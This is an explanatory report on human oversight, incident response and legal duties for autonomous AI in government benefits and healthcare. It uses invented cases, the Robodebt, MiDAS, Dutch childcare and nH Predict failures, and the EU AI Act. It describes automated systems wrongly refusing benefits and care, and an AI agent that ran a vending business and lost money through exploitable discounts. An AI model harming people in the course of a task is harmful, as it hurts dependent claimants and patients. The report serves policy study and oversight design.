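# Human oversight and incident response for autonomous AI in government and healthcare

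## What is an autonomous AI system in a public service, and what does overseeing it involve?

An autonomous AI system is an AI system whose output takes effect, in some or all cases, without a person approving it first. In a public service, the output might be a decision that someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, or a renewed prescription sent to a pharmacy. Human oversight consists of the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct, override or stop such a system. Public bodies have processed claims by computer for decades, but software that makes judgments officials or clinicians used to make, and then carries out the result, is newer. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs.

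Whether an AI system is autonomous depends more on how an office uses it than on the technology, so the same program can be autonomous in one office but not in another where someone has to sign off on its output. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and that may do so with "varying levels of autonomy". Governments differ on which simpler software to include. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers rules-based systems when they replace or assist an official's judgment. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies use AI, excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

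### Two invented cases

Suppose Ruth has lost a warehouse job and claims unemployment benefit online. The agency's software checks that she has filled in every field, fetches her employer's payroll records and compares them with her claim. The records show a payment three weeks after the date she gave as her last day. The payment is holiday pay she earned before leaving, which doesn't count against her under the scheme's rules. But the software was trained on past claims, in which a late payment usually meant that the person was still working, so it produces a high probability of undeclared work. A five-minute phone call to the employer would confirm that the payment was holiday pay.

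What happens next depends on what the agency allows the software to do. It could show an officer a score, draft advice to refuse the claim, or refuse the claim itself. It could also act on its own refusal by sending the letter, stopping a housing supplement that depends on the claim, and opening a case to recover the advance Ruth has already spent.

Daniel, also invented, has a week of blood pressure tablets left. He renews his prescription through the process that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described for Doctronic's service. A chatbot confirms his identity, asks about his prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If there are no issues, it renews the prescription and sends it to a local pharmacy; otherwise it transfers him to a doctor. Daniel has been taking ibuprofen every day for a bad knee. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure,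 and he bought it without a prescription, so the database has no record of it. If the chatbot asks about painkillers and he mentions the ibuprofen, it should transfer him to a doctor. If not, it renews his tablets for another 90 days without anyone measuring his blood pressure.

Utah officials disagree about whether renewing a prescription is administrative or clinical work. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* presents renewals as routine, guideline-based administrative work that slows clinics down. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a fresh look at doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The department's description seems about right for a stable patient, as does the board's for Daniel. Nobody can tell the two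 patients apart until a person or system has asked the right questions, so a good part of the clinical work is working out which kind of patient is asking for the renewal.

### Recommending, deciding and acting

| What the software does | Ruth's claim | Daniel's renewal | When a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Shows an officer a fraud score or advice to refuse | Drafts a renewal for a doctor | Before anything takes effect |
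| Decides | Refuses the claim | Approves another 90 days; staff pass it to the pharmacy | After the decision, on appeal or review |
| Acts | Sends the refusal, stops the supplement, starts recovery | Sends the prescription to the pharmacy | After the action, or during it if someone is watching |

A scoring tool produces a number, a ranking or a flag, and leaves the decision to an official. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of worked examples for the AI Act, includes a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a human case handler. The Commission still puts this system in the strictest category that the Act permits, because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay or suspension. An applicant could wait six weeks for money because of a score, even though nobody has refused the application. Software that only works out which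 office should handle an application is not in this category.

An automated decision is one that software makes on its own. The Government of Canada calls this full automation, and counts a decision as partly automated whenever an officer sees a score, summary or recommendation from the system during the process.

An AI agent carries out a task over several steps by using software tools, such as those for sending messages or changing records. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe a loop in which the system infers a next step, calls a tool, observes the result and uses it to choose the following step. On Ruth's claim, an agent might query the payroll database, notice the odd payment, email the employer, read the reply and update her file. This could produce a better outcome than a bare score, since the agent might find out about the holiday pay, or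 a worse one, since a misread reply affects everything the agent does afterwards.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates the difference with a 2025 test in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock competently, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and did not notice when employees exploited its discounts. The losses built up over many small actions, so a checker looking for one bad output would have found little to reject. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices but then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's, so good results in one setting did not reliably predict results in the next.

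A model's capability does not determine what it is allowed to do, so even a weak model can hold broad credentials. Zhu and Cai write an agent as *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*): the model, the "harness" of surrounding software that holds its tools and permissions, the environment it acts on, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Daniel's chatbot can send prescriptions because someone connected it to the pharmacy. Without that connection, it could only make recommendations. The four components do not include Ruth and Daniel, who neither delegated the task nor operate the system. Zhu and Cai therefore want separate channels through which affected people can receive notice, contest a result and obtain a remedy.

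The line between recommending and deciding is also harder to draw in practice than in theory. Kupor (2026), the director of the US government's personnel agency, tells agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* to look at what actually justifies a decision. If officials ratify the AI's output without independently reviewing the record, the output is a principal basis for the decision, whoever formally approved it. The guidance concerns hiring, but the same reasoning applies to other decisions. An officer who opens Ruth's payroll file and reasons from it is treating the AI's output as a recommendation. If the officer instead clicks "confirm" on forty refusals in a morning, the AI has probably made those decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong, makes officers more likely to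 confirm outputs without reviewing them.

### Three ways to supervise

Prior approval, or "human in the loop", means a person must approve each output before it takes effect. A doctor would read Daniel's answers and sign the renewal before the pharmacy received anything.

Under live monitoring, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. An official might follow the day's refusals on a screen and halt the system if the number suddenly doubled.

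In retrospective review, a person checks all or a sample of the system's decisions after they take effect. Checking a sample takes little staff time, but Ruth may have missed her rent by the time a reviewer opens her file.

A service can combine these and change the mix over time. In staged authorisation, for example, a system starts under close supervision and gains independence as it proves safe in use. All three depend on escalation, which means passing a case, or a warning about the system itself, to a person with the authority to deal with it. A doctor with ten seconds for each renewal and a doctor with ten minutes are both giving prior approval, so the labels are little guide to quality. The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, says the effectiveness of oversight depends on its design and on how people carry it out. It asks for more formal and fail-safe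 arrangements where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter ones elsewhere.

### Who answers for the system

Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses it. In Ruth's case, a software company would be the provider and the benefits agency the deployer. One organisation can hold both roles, and often another company built the underlying model. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model providers have more technical expertise, while system providers and deployers better understand the setting. With Ruth's holiday pay, the agency's caseworkers know what a late payment can mean, but the software company is the one that can change how the system treats it.

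The strictest duties apply to uses of AI that carry one of two legal labels. The EU AI Act uses "high-risk AI", which includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits and services. In US federal policy, OMB applies the label "high-impact AI" to systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights, safety or access to services. The US policy binds only federal agencies, so a federal hospital that used AI to renew Daniel's prescription would have to consider whether the label applies, but a private telehealth company would not.

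### Incidents and near misses

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, name the stages by which Ruth's claim can go wrong. A hazard is a condition of the system, here the model's tendency to treat late payments as evidence of work. The hazard becomes a situation when the system meets the outside world, as when the agency switches it on and claims with holiday pay start to arrive. A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, either by chance or because someone caught it, as when an officer spots the mistake before the refusal goes out. If the refusal stands and Ruth loses her flat, that is a harm event. Wei and Heim count both near misses and harm events as incidents.

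As of July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an AI incident. In the definitions presented in *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body, reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* includes near misses among patient safety incidents. But Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024), in *Updating Eindhoven*, consulted clinicians, regulators and people from other safety-critical industries and found no clear agreement on what a near miss is. So if a pharmacist asks a patient about painkillers and sends him back to a doctor before any harm occurs, one organisation would count an incident and another would not. There is a good case for counting near misses, because an error that one officer catches may later reach a busier officer who misses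 it.

A "serious incident" is a narrower category, and the law requires someone to report it. Under the EU AI Act, it is one in which the system led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A stroke that followed from Daniel's renewal would qualify. Ruth's refusal would most likely have to qualify as a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

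### Why public services raise the stakes

Ruth cannot take her claim to a rival agency. Recital 58 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's stated reasoning, describes people who apply for public benefits and healthcare as typically dependent on them and "in a vulnerable position in relation to the responsible authorities". This dependence affects oversight as well as fairness. A shop that treats customers badly loses sales and notices. If Ruth gives up and borrows from her sister, the agency's figures show one fewer claim, with no sign of an error. OMB warns of a similar problem, in which an AI application "silently declines to take an action" and no one realises that there was a decision.

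The software also repeats its errors. If the agency handles 200,000 claims a year, 2 percent of them include late holiday pay, and the software refuses all of those, 4,000 people lose their benefit for the same bad reason. One confused caseworker would have got only part of one caseload wrong. However, a uniform error is easy to find if it is common. A random check of 100 decisions has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of these refusals. For an error that affects one claim in a thousand, which is still 200 people a year, the chance is about 10 percent. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises the mistake.

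A refusal also has legal force until someone overturns it, and Ruth has to get it overturned while she has no income. An appeal can at least restore her money with arrears, but it cannot reverse a stroke.

The human alternative also carries risks. Doctors are scarce and appointments cost money, which *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* gives as the reasons for the pilot. If Daniel cannot get an appointment, he may run out of tablets. A fair comparison sets the AI system against the service people actually receive, including its delays and mistakes.

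### How oversight, incident response and assurance connect

Suppose a reviewer opens Ruth's file in a random check and recognises the holiday pay. Oversight has found an error, but correcting the file helps only Ruth, and the other 3,999 people depend on incident response. Someone with the authority has to stop the automatic refusals and move these claims to the fallback, the usually manual process that keeps the service running when the AI system is off. The agency then has to find everyone the system refused for the same reason, pay them what it owes and get the provider to fix the fault. It can do this only if the system recorded why it refused each claim.

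Assurance evidence is evidence, gathered before anyone depends on these arrangements, that they will work. The agency could mix test claims that include holiday pay in with ordinary ones and count how many its reviewers catch. It could also switch the system off for a day and time how long caseworkers take to take over the queue. A safety case uses such results as evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Zhu and Cai would widen a system's authority only where, among other conditions, there is evidence that failures can be detected and safely recovered from. They find that published research documents what agents can operate far better than it documents recovery or independent checking.

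Evidence has to be collected after launch too, through post-market monitoring, the systematic collection of data on how a system performs in use, including real incidents. If reviewers had overlooked refusals like Ruth's for six months, the agency would have to fix the review process as well as the software, because its safety case relied on reviewers noticing such refusals.

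## What went wrong in earlier automated public services?

Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands have used software to help accuse thousands of people of fraud or debt, and later had to compensate many of them. A fourth case, over a tool that an American health insurer uses to predict how long patients need nursing care, is still in court. Most of this software was simple. Australia's system did arithmetic, and Michigan's seems to have followed fixed rules. The Dutch tax authority did use machine learning, but much of the harm came from the policy that officials applied to the people its system flagged.

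### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Its central method, income averaging, was a simple rule that used no machine learning. The government spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight.

Averaging a year's earnings across fortnights gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. Suppose Ruth earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job, and truthfully declares no earnings for the 13 fortnights in which she claims benefit. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight she was unemployed. The method is least accurate for people who move in and out of jobs, who are also the people who claim benefits for part of a year.

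A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to compel evidence, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. The report's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), calls averaging income without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The commission also found that the scheme broke the income calculation rules in the Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. So the software correctly carried out a calculation that the government had no legal basis to rely on.

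No official had to check the averaged figure against payslips before the government raised a debt. The recipient had to do that, and might need records from several years earlier. The commission wrote that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", in a passage that the prime minister quoted (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 each. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped relying on averaging alone. The scheme continued even though several oversight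 bodies held inquiries and a tribunal repeatedly struck down the use of averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts.

In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based on averaging. The prime minister at the time apologised. These steps came too late for some families. Mothers told the commission that their children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

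### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $52 million system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to find improper payments. Between 2013 and 2015, it automatically accused tens of thousands of people, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). The state later acknowledged that no person had checked the computer's conclusions, and that the state had made things worse by automatically imposing large fines and penalties.

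MiDAS appears to have been a rules-based system. In its response to a state audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explains that on claims under the federal pandemic relief law, MiDAS could decide fraud only for a few listed issues, such as pay or availability for work, because nobody had programmed it for the others. A model trained on past cases would not usually have such limits. The agency wrote its response years after the false accusations, so it is an inference that the earlier version was also rules-based.

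The accusations were of "intentional misrepresentation", which is a finding about intent. Nobody can establish intent from two records that disagree, like Ruth's claim and her employer's payroll, without asking why they disagree.

Claimants sued in 2015, alleging that the state had seized their property without due process. The agency fought the case up to the state Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that the plaintiffs could receive monetary compensation (Michigan Public, 2022). The parties settled for $20 million that October, and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024. About 3,000 people share the money (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), an average of around $6,700 each before legal fees.

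The settlement leaves out most of the people MiDAS accused. It covers only claimants who received a fraud finding between October 2013 and August 2015 and whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. In December 2023, more than eight years after the lawsuit began, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was still promising to replace what it called an "antiquated" technology system (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023).

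### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

NL Times (2020) reported that, from 2012, the Dutch tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document wrongly or paid too little of their share of childcare costs. It stopped their allowance without giving reasons and reclaimed what it had already paid. It also treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion.

Officials used machine learning to choose whom to suspect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to contain inaccuracies. It explains that self-learning algorithms of this type change how they work without anyone programming the change. Removing nationality from the inputs might not have made the scores fair, because a seemingly neutral detail such as a postcode can stand in for it. Officials, not the model, took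 allowances away, under an all-or-nothing approach in which a family could lose everything it had received over a small mistake.

The affair became public in 2018. By early 2021 a parliamentary inquiry had found an "unprecedented injustice" and the government had resigned. Dutch News (2021) put the number of people labelled as fraudsters at 10,000 or more, some of whom had lost jobs, marriages or homes. A later estimate is about 26,000.

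A second Dutch parliamentary inquiry examined how this could have happened and published its findings in the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"). It blamed parliament for approving poor laws and then failing to correct them. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), it also blamed the Council of State, the highest administrative court, for upholding the all-or-nothing approach for years despite knowing its "disastrous consequences".

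The tax authority had failed to distinguish fraud from paperwork errors, and compensating the victims has been expensive and inaccurate. The government promised each family at least €30,000, and by February 2024 it had also taken on €887 million of parents' debts, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024). In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 parents had received €30,000 or more without being real victims. If that is right, the mistaken payments come to at least €600 million. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that officials had warned about such payments.

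### nH Predict

The American case involves a private company spending public money. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and older, and more than half of those eligible now get it through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to provide the cover. Insurers often require "prior authorization", meaning their agreement to pay before treatment begins. (This is a different thing from prior approval, the human check on an AI system's output.)

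UnitedHealthcare, one of the largest of these insurers, began using nH Predict in July 2019. The tool comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealthcare's parent group bought in 2020. It is a model that predicts what care a patient will need after leaving hospital, whereas Robodebt used a fixed calculation. One document in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, shows a projection that a patient would need 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients". The patient's attorney said that naviHealth refused further cover on day 17. The company has not had to reveal the tool's source code or the data behind it, so outsiders cannot say exactly how it calculates its predictions.

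Former patients and their families sued in November 2023, after the news outlet STAT investigated the tool. They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. The estate of Gene Lokken is the lead plaintiff. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that Lokken was hospitalized in May 2022, that records show a fractured leg and ankle, and that his plan did not cover the services he received after the denial, but it denies liability. The company has said throughout that medical directors make the decisions, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reported.

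In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the legal claims because federal law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. Those two rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, in which it told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their insurance claims. The court therefore has to decide whether members received the human review they were promised, which is a separate question from whether the predictions were good. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on the tool's design and use, staff incentives and the work of its internal AI Review Board.

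No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. In May, the judge gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). These dates may slip, because in September the same judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence, moved a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the schedule (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

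The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knew the tool "has a 90% error rate", as quoted in Law360's *Insurer's Dismissal Motion Partially Denied In Suit Alleging It Illegally Employs AI* (2025). A related allegation is that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. Even if so, the overall error rate could be much lower, because people who appeal are not a random sample, and some of them probably win because they send in records that the first reviewer never had.

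Official figures raise a similar concern but don't settle it. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers reviewed denied 12 percent of requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those. So out of every 100 denials, about 17 were reversed and 82 were never appealed. If the unappealed denials were wrong only half as often as the appealed ones, then in another 39 of every 100 denials, patients would have been refused care that their plan should have covered.

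NaviHealth denied 14 percent of the admission requests it handled, and insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials on appeal. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate subcommittee that the nH Predict algorithm does not decide admissions, so these figures are better evidence about naviHealth's reviewing than about the algorithm.

The same caution applies to the Senate report's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for these facilities rose from 1.4 percent in 2019 to 12.6 percent in 2022. NaviHealth took over managing these cases during that period, so staff, instructions and software all changed at around the same time.

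### What the cases have in common

| Case | Software | Human check | Period | People affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed arithmetic | None required on the averaged income | July 2015 to November 2019 | Over 400,000 | All averaging debts cut to zero; class action settled |
| MiDAS | Probably fixed rules | None, as the state acknowledged | 2013 to 2015 | Tens of thousands | $20 million for about 3,000 people |
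| Dutch childcare benefits | Machine-learning risk scores | Officials applied an all-or-nothing policy | From 2012; public in 2018 | At least 10,000; later estimate 26,000 | At least €30,000 per family, plus debt relief |
| nH Predict | Predictive model | Doctors decide, says the company; plaintiffs dispute it | From July 2019 | Not established | None; case pending |

Michigan is the simplest case, because nobody checked the findings. Adding a reviewer would have helped, but only if the reviewer was free to disagree. STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. For a projection of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. If the goal applied to each patient, a clinician who thought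 someone needed three more days would have had to miss the target to say so. A goal for the average stay would leave more room. The company calls the tool "a guide". It also told the court that thousands of current and former employees had taken part in decisions to end cover, which shows that people were involved but not how much they decided. Even without a target, automation bias makes reviewers more likely to agree with the algorithm.

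Software can also influence decisions that people still formally make. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a different tool, which approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. Clinicians who used it worked faster and denied more requests. According to the company's minutes, this was because they found evidence against approval that the original review had missed. That may well be true, but a tool that mostly finds reasons to refuse will produce more refusals even if each reason is sound.

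Complaints failed in Australia and the Netherlands for nearly opposite reasons. Australian tribunal members saw that averaging was wrong, but they ruled on one person's debt at a time, and the government kept using the method on everyone else. The Dutch Council of State could have changed the whole policy but approved it. An appeal route needs reviewers who recognise the error and whose findings reach someone who can switch the system off. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a summary on a law blog, notes that the commission also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, two offices outside the welfare department whose job includes catching such problems.

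In all four cases, the institution acted first and left the person to undo the result. Australians had to find old payslips, and Dutch parents had to rebut an accusation without knowing the reasons for it. A patient in a nursing facility has to appeal while recovering from an injury or illness. People who are ill, broke or frightened often give up, as Ruth might. If an insurer judged its decisions by complaints, it would count the 82 denials that nobody appealed as correct.

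In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group met to explore using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. Such predictions could help a company correct bad denials before issuing them, but they could equally help it identify denials that patients are unlikely to appeal. The Senate report does not establish which use the group intended.

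### Were these failures of law and management?

The record supports much of the view that technology had little to do with these failures. Income averaging would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done it by hand. Even a perfectly accurate Dutch risk model would have subjected families to a policy that ruined them for small mistakes. The second Dutch inquiry examined fraud policy and public services in general, and it criticized people and institutions. Even the nH Predict case now depends on a contract.

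If this is right, neither a better model nor a human reviewer applying the same bad rule would have prevented these harms. Someone has to check that the rule is lawful and proportionate before anyone automates it.

But the objection understates what the software made practical. Averaging a year's income takes seconds, by hand or by machine, while checking whether the average is true takes much longer. Suppose an officer needs three hours to obtain payslips and reconcile them with a claim. For 400,000 people, that is 1.2 million hours, or around 700 working years. A government that had to assign an officer to every file would have had much more reason to ask whether the exercise was worthwhile, and hundreds of officers would have seen the same mistake.

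Errors in a simple rule are also easier to demonstrate than errors in a model that learns from data. Anyone who sees the averaging rule can show why it fails, as in the example of Ruth, and tribunals worked it out from individual cases. A patient who receives a prediction of 16.6 days cannot show that the model is systematically wrong, because that takes data on many patients, which the insurer holds. The nH Predict plaintiffs waited more than two years for an order to produce documents about the tool's design, and the order excluded its source code and underlying data.

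The institutions have not obviously changed much either. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9 percent of skilled nursing requests in June 2024, slightly more than in 2022, and reversed 99.7 percent of the denials that patients appealed, according to a July letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). The senators asked whether the company still bars AI from making final denials. The federal government is now testing AI tools for prior authorization in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required it, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. The outcome will probably depend less on the tools' accuracy than on what reviewers are free to do with their output and how many denied patients have their cases reviewed again.

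## What human oversight do government rules require?

A benefits agency can avoid some rules on automated decisions by having an officer review its software's output, but other rules still apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers only decisions that software makes without real human involvement, and the UK's version is similar. The EU AI Act, Canada's directive for federal departments and US federal policy can apply even if a person signs every decision.

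The rules also differ in which software they cover, and the newer ones exclude the crudest systems. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act and US federal policy both leave out software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt used such a rule to spread income over fortnights, so neither would have covered it or, probably, MiDAS. Article 22 of the GDPR and Canada's directive have no such exception.

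### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is about the design of high-risk systems, so it falls on the provider. The provider has to supply the system in a form that lets the people who supervise it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
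- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For benefits and healthcare, Article 14 does not require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect. A system that refuses Ruth's claim by itself could comply, provided an official can reverse the refusal and switch the system off. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

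This wording suits a system with a single output better than it suits an agent. Suppose an agent has refused Ruth's claim, stopped her housing supplement and opened a debt case. An official who reverses the refusal has dealt with only one of the three actions. Effective oversight presumably means the official can also find and undo the other two, but the article does not specify this.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority is probably the hardest of these to secure. The clinicians who worked with nH Predict's projections may have been well qualified, but if STAT's reporting is right, their managers expected them to keep stays within 1 percent of the projected days.

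The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. (Article 73 separately requires providers to report serious incidents.)

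Article 26 does not limit how many cases an overseer handles. An agency could appoint a well-trained officer with full power to overturn refusals and then send that officer 400 refusals a day, which leaves little more than a minute for each.

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to some lenders and insurers. Ruth's agency would have to describe:

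- the process in which it will use the software
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the software is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people could suffer
- how human oversight will work
- what the agency will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The agency then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but doesn't need its approval. This rule would have required the Dutch tax authority to write down, before using its risk model, what could happen to a family that the model flagged by mistake. Officials might not have acted on the answer, since parliament and the highest administrative court backed the all-or-nothing policy.

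### When the EU duties begin

None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new date depends on why a system is high-risk. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including the assessment of eligibility for public benefits and healthcare services, the duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI systems that are high-risk under the product safety laws listed in Annex I, including the one on medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

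Ruth's claim falls under the earlier date. Daniel's chatbot would probably fall under the later one, if medical device law treats it as a device that needs an outside assessment. In that case Article 27 would not apply to it, because that article requires an impact assessment only for Annex III uses.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply if the system was on the market or in service before the duties began. They must comply sooner if its design changes significantly.

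The 2030 date was already in the original Act. But the postponement also moved the cut-off for counting as an existing system, which greatly affects anything an agency buys in the meantime. If Ruth's agency first put its software into service in October 2026, the original timetable would have required the software to comply from its first day. It now counts as an existing system, so the 16-month postponement gives the agency nearly four more years, until August 2030, to comply.

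The regulation's recitals extend the grace period to later units of the same type and model, if the provider lawfully sold one before the cut-off and the design stays the same. For systems intended for private users, the grace period has no end date. This gives providers some reason to keep an old design, even where a redesign would make the system easier to supervise.

The same regulation weakened the more general training duty in Article 4, which had required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, they now only have to support the development of that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Article 26's requirement for trained overseers has not changed, but until it applies, the weaker duty is the only training rule in the Act that covers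 most benefits officers.

### Does a human reviewer make a system less than high-risk?

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agency cannot avoid these duties by having an officer confirm every refusal. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which human review does not change. The Commission treats oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, so oversight cannot also be a reason to exempt them.

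There is a narrow way out. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk because it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
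- prepares for an assessment

Human involvement can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but the European Commission says that a provider cannot earn the exemption just by requiring such involvement. A system that profiles people can never qualify. Software that uses Ruth's personal data to estimate how likely she is to be hiding work almost certainly profiles her, but a tool that only checks whether she filled in every field probably qualifies.

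The draft also covers providers who might split a system into parts that look harmless. In handling Ruth's claim, one module could fetch payroll records, another compare the dates and a third draft the letter. If their joint output materially influences the decision, the Commission would assess them as a single system. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that coordinate linked actions. A component is excluded from this combined assessment only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the examination of the individual case.

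The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a help page for companies and public bodies, still listed them as a draft in September, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final version would only be the Commission's interpretation, and the courts would have final authority over what the law means.

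### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Until December 2027, the EU-wide rule that most protects people affected by automated decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

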